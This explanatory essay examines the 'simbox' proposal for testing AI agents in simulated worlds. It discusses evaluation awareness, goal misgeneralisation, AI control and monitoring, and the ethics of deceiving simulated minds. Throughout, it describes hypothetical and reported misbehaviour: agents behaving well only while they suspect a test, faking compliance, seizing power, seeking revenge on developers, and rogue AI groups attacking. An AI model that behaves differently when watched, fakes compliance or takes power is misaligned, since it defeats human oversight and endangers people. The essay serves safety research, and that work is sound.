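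In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. An agent that tries to please its judges has to guess what they want, and if it guesses wrong, the test can make it look worse than it is.

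An OpenAI researcher is more pessimistic in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (September 2026). The researcher expects models to read the safety protocols and the code they run in, and fears that if models become any more capable than today's, their good behaviour in tests may no longer count as evidence. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that awareness doesn't always produce good behaviour, but if the prediction is even partly right, the simbox has an important advantage because its agents have no protocols to read.

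### Tests with power at stake

Judges would score many smaller choices before the final exam, in which the winning agent either dies to revive the others or keeps its power. Cannell would draw panels of judges at random, combine their scores, and train simple AI systems to predict those scores so that developers could score far more situations than people have time for.

Repeated scoring matters because his agents are supposed to start out selfish, driven by a desire for influence, and become altruistic as they mature, so a good design could fail an early test. An agent that changes too soon may not have learned enough about others to help them, and one that changes too late may already be powerful while it is still selfish.

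Cannell told McCluskey that a well-meaning agent might conquer the world to stop a worse one, and that the real test is what it does afterwards. Judging the agent would then depend heavily on its last few decisions, since a benevolent conqueror and a selfish one could look much the same until then.

Cannell also suggests letting the losers do the judging. Developers would run several worlds in parallel, copy out the agents that lost, living or dead, and let each choose which world to come back to. He compares this with an economic mechanism that measures how someone's choice affects everybody else. For a winner i, the effect is

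E = Σ [uⱼ(winner's world) − uⱼ(comparison world)], summed over every other agent j,

where uⱼ is how good agent j finds a world. Suppose three losers rate the winner's world at 8, 6 and 1, and the comparison world at 5 each. Then E = 3 + 1 − 4 = 0. Two of the three would choose the winner's world, yet the winner has done as much harm as good, so counting choices alone could pass an agent that treats a minority terribly. Still, the idea removes some of the dependence on the judges' taste, and the losers have a strong reason to choose carefully.

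The winner mostly saves other AI agents, which makes the exam a weaker test of how the winner would treat people. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, describes recent attacks by rogue groups of AI agents, some of which sacrificed themselves for their group. Agents like these might well die to revive their companions, but they would still be dangerous to everyone else.

David Silver, the founder of Ineffable Intelligence, thinks simulations have a related safety benefit because they let developers watch how agents treat lesser intelligences. This is worth checking because the XLand agents became more inclined to dominate agents with much less training.

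An important difference between people and a weak villager is that people could switch the agent off. A designer could include this by giving some of the weaker characters authority over the agent. For example, a slow-witted king might order it to give up a spell that it knows how to use better than he does.

### Agents that believe in judgement

Cannell dismisses the idea of agents waking up and hacking their way out of the simulation as "bad sci-fi". He thinks religion is the larger problem, because fear of a god's judgement can spoil the test. Under the formula, even a weak belief is enough. An agent that thinks eternal punishment would be 1,000 times as bad as power would be good behaves well whenever p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

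Human history is discouraging here because belief in an afterlife with some form of judgement arose repeatedly, in the Americas as well as in Europe and Asia. Cannell considers reincarnation nearly as bad for his purposes, since it usually depends on moral conduct. He finds some hope in Confucianism, which paid little attention to the afterlife, and in the variety of Greek philosophy. Atheists would make better test subjects, but he notes that atheism became common late in history and may need the support of science. A low-technology world has little science, so keeping computers out also makes these religious beliefs more likely.

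Cannell would invent religions to avoid this. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a religion whose gods judge people on something other than altruism would be risky, because a false idea of what the judges want can also distort behaviour. For example, if agents believe that only death in battle earns a place in paradise, a kind agent might start a war so that others could get in. A religion whose gods don't judge people at all would be safer.

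Judges could instead search the agents' thoughts for religious motives, but Cannell expects that doing this for every important decision would take too many resources. Finding out once what each agent believes would take far fewer. A travelling priest could perhaps ask each agent what happens after death, and the judges could discard the results of those that expect to be judged then.

McCluskey thinks Cannell overestimates how closely AIs will resemble people, and adds that a religion like Christianity or Islam might need a prohibitively large simulated population to develop. He may be right about agents that start with random weights, but agents that learn to read from stories people wrote could pick up the idea of judgement from a single fable.

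### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

A test can also mislead when the agent suspects nothing. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using CoinRun, one of the Procgen games.

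In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers could not tell from the agents' scores which of the two they had learned. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it less often.

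Another of their games rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. Agents in a simbox could seek power in the same way. An agent that has always needed more magic to protect its village might keep gathering magic after the village is safe.

In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing reward. An agent raised among kind villagers might likewise have learned only to copy its neighbours.

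Developers had not tested these agents in a situation where the intended goal and the learned one led to different actions. The agents were not hiding anything. In a simbox, the equivalent of "go right" might be "help those I grew up with". This is almost the same as helping everyone while the agent is in the village, but in our world it would leave out nearly all of humanity.

Applying the CoinRun remedy here would mean varying who needs help, much as OpenAI varied the friction for its robot hand. The one in need could be a neighbour, a stranger, an enemy or a creature of another species. But a simbox designer can't vary whether the agent knows about computers and the people who run them, because the restriction keeps that knowledge out of every test. The agent gains it only on release.

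*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) helps to separate what a simbox can establish from what it can't. Carlsmith calls a situation a dangerous input if an AI in it could succeed in going rogue. Developers can't safely experiment on dangerous inputs, so he proposes that they make the AI follow instructions on safe ones, make sure it isn't faking compliance, and then study how its behaviour carries over until they can predict what it will do on dangerous ones.

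Cannell's final exam falls between the two categories. The agent correctly believes it can take over its world, but ours is in no danger. If the agent knows nothing of our world, it also has no reason to fake good behaviour. Developers would then have direct evidence of how an agent behaves when it has real power over others, which is hard to get in any other way. They would still have to extrapolate from its behaviour in a magical kingdom to its behaviour in a data centre.

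A large number of successful tests can make this evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose 100 agents take the exam and all of them save the others. If each had a 3% chance of failing, all 100 would still pass about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a failure rate of 3% remains plausible. This calculation assumes the agents are independent, but Cannell's parallel copies share most of their memory. A hundred passes from near-identical copies may provide little more evidence than a few from unrelated agents, and all the tests take place in the same kind of world.

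### How large a world the test needs

McCluskey's concern about realism is mostly about the other people in the restricted world. He thinks a small village would be enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but that only a larger society would show how an agent treats outsiders. He asks what an AI's equivalent would be of Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain stable relationships with about 150 people. An AI that can keep track of a million acquaintances might not treat anyone as a stranger until its world was far larger than a village.

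He also worries that an agent in a world with few resources may have modest plans only because it can't attempt anything larger. But if the world seems to offer as much as ours, the agent may try to use a whole planet for some project, find that the simulation can't support it, and become suspicious.

Cannell replied that he didn't see why testing alignment should take more realism than testing intelligence. He argued that most of the computation goes into the agents' minds, and that training many of them in parallel produces a fair-sized population anyway. Simple characters like those in games, he said, could make up the rest of the population. McCluskey remained sceptical that a large enough population would take so little extra computation.

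Cannell's answer addresses the size of the population better than its variety. Agents that share most of their memories are poor substitutes for strangers, and Cannell himself warns that too much sharing would produce a hive mind. Simple characters could serve as strangers, but an agent might treat them badly on the reasonable grounds that they seem to have no inner life. Designers could get more variety by raising groups of agents in separate worlds and then bringing the groups together, but this would use more memory.

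### When the agent learns the truth

Cannell's final system is retrained from scratch, so it has no memory of living in a village. But its entire training differs from that of the agents that developers tested, which creates a difficulty within his own design.

Cannell's agents come to care about others through a simple built-in detector that must find the part of the growing network that has learned to represent what others want. He compares this to animal development and notes that it can go wrong if early experience is too unusual, as when a young bird imprints on the wrong thing. A design that developed well in a hundred simulated villages might fix on something else when trained on the internet. Developers would need to test the final system too, but by then it could have read about simboxes.

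In the later version of the plan, the same agent leaves the simulation and learns about computers, which give it new powers, such as the ability to copy itself. At about the same time, it learns who made it, that they can switch it off, and that its past was staged.

The new powers raise G in the formula, because the agent has more to gain from a takeover. The probability of a test, p, probably rises too, because an agent that has just learned its first world was fake has good reason to suspect the second. A selfish agent might therefore behave very well at first. But p would fall as the agent saw more detail that no simulator could plausibly fake. Its behaviour could then change months after a seemingly smooth release, so developers should expect to learn little from the first few months.

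Monitoring would have to continue after that. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A simbox could add to these methods, but a good score in a simbox wouldn't be a reason to drop them.

The later version raises the concern that the agent will want revenge when it learns that developers lied to it and ended many earlier AIs, some of which may have suffered. As a safeguard, it proposes a rehearsal in which characters controlled by people lie to AIs inside the simbox, insult them and kill some of them. Developers would then see whether the survivors stayed benevolent after becoming the stronger party. The paper compares this with expecting police officers to keep their tempers after a colleague's murder, but admits that the rehearsal might be very cruel.

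The rehearsal would show how an agent handles a grudge against someone in its own world, but learning that the world itself was a deception is a different kind of shock. Developers could approximate that discovery by moving an agent from its village to a second invented world, where the inhabitants explain that they created the first. This would show how agents of that design react without teaching them about computers. But the agent would then know that it has makers who might be watching, so its later behaviour would be weaker evidence.

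An agent that passes the altruism test is also the most likely to mind what happened to its neighbours. Unlike a selfish agent, one that truly cared about the other villagers will want to know where they are, and the developers may have deleted them.

### What developers owe the agents

Nobody knows whether agents like these could suffer. If they could, a project that runs thousands of dangerous lives, and ends most of them, might do enormous harm. Forum writers use the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of a computation that has moral value. The later version of the plan lists mind crime among the possible failures and calls for a public debate, comparing the question to how people treat laboratory and farm animals.

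Cannell thinks humanity's survival matters more for now than duties to AIs, and writes that it will be a good day when the two matter equally. But he accepts a form of the golden rule, that people should treat simulated minds as they would want to be treated if they were simulated, and he proposes some concessions that would take few resources.

One option is to avoid pain or fake it where possible. Faking should work for the minor characters, because the test depends on what the agent believes about them, not on what they feel. But it wouldn't protect the agent itself, and characters whose pain is faked couldn't vote on which world to return to, because the vote requires minds with preferences. The most informative tests therefore carry the greatest moral risk.

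Another concession is to store agents instead of deleting them, so that someone could revive them later. Cannell put the cost of storing a mind of about 10 terabytes at roughly $100 a year in 2022. At that price, keeping 1,000 agents would cost $100,000 a year, or 1% of what he allows for a single training run. He expects that reviving them will eventually be cheap too. A mind running on 10 watts would use

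10 W × 8,760 hours ≈ 88 kWh

in a year, which he rounds up to 100 kWh, or about $10 of electricity.

Storing the agents addresses the problem of ending their lives, but the test still requires deceiving them. An agent can't consent to an experiment that depends on the agent not knowing about it. A commenter on the later plan objected to the whole approach, arguing that once an AI's mind is similar enough to a human one, alignment has to be more cooperative than adversarial and has to involve the real world. The plan's author replied that if this is true, there are no second chances, because every attempt would take place in the real world.

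A compromise would be to deceive agents only during the test and then tell them the truth, with their neighbours safely in storage and some prospect of a life afterwards. This would be kinder and give a benevolent agent less to resent, but it would be harder to offer to agents that chose power and left everyone else dead. Cannell expects that nobody will want to use resources on a completely selfish mind, so those agents would probably stay in storage indefinitely.
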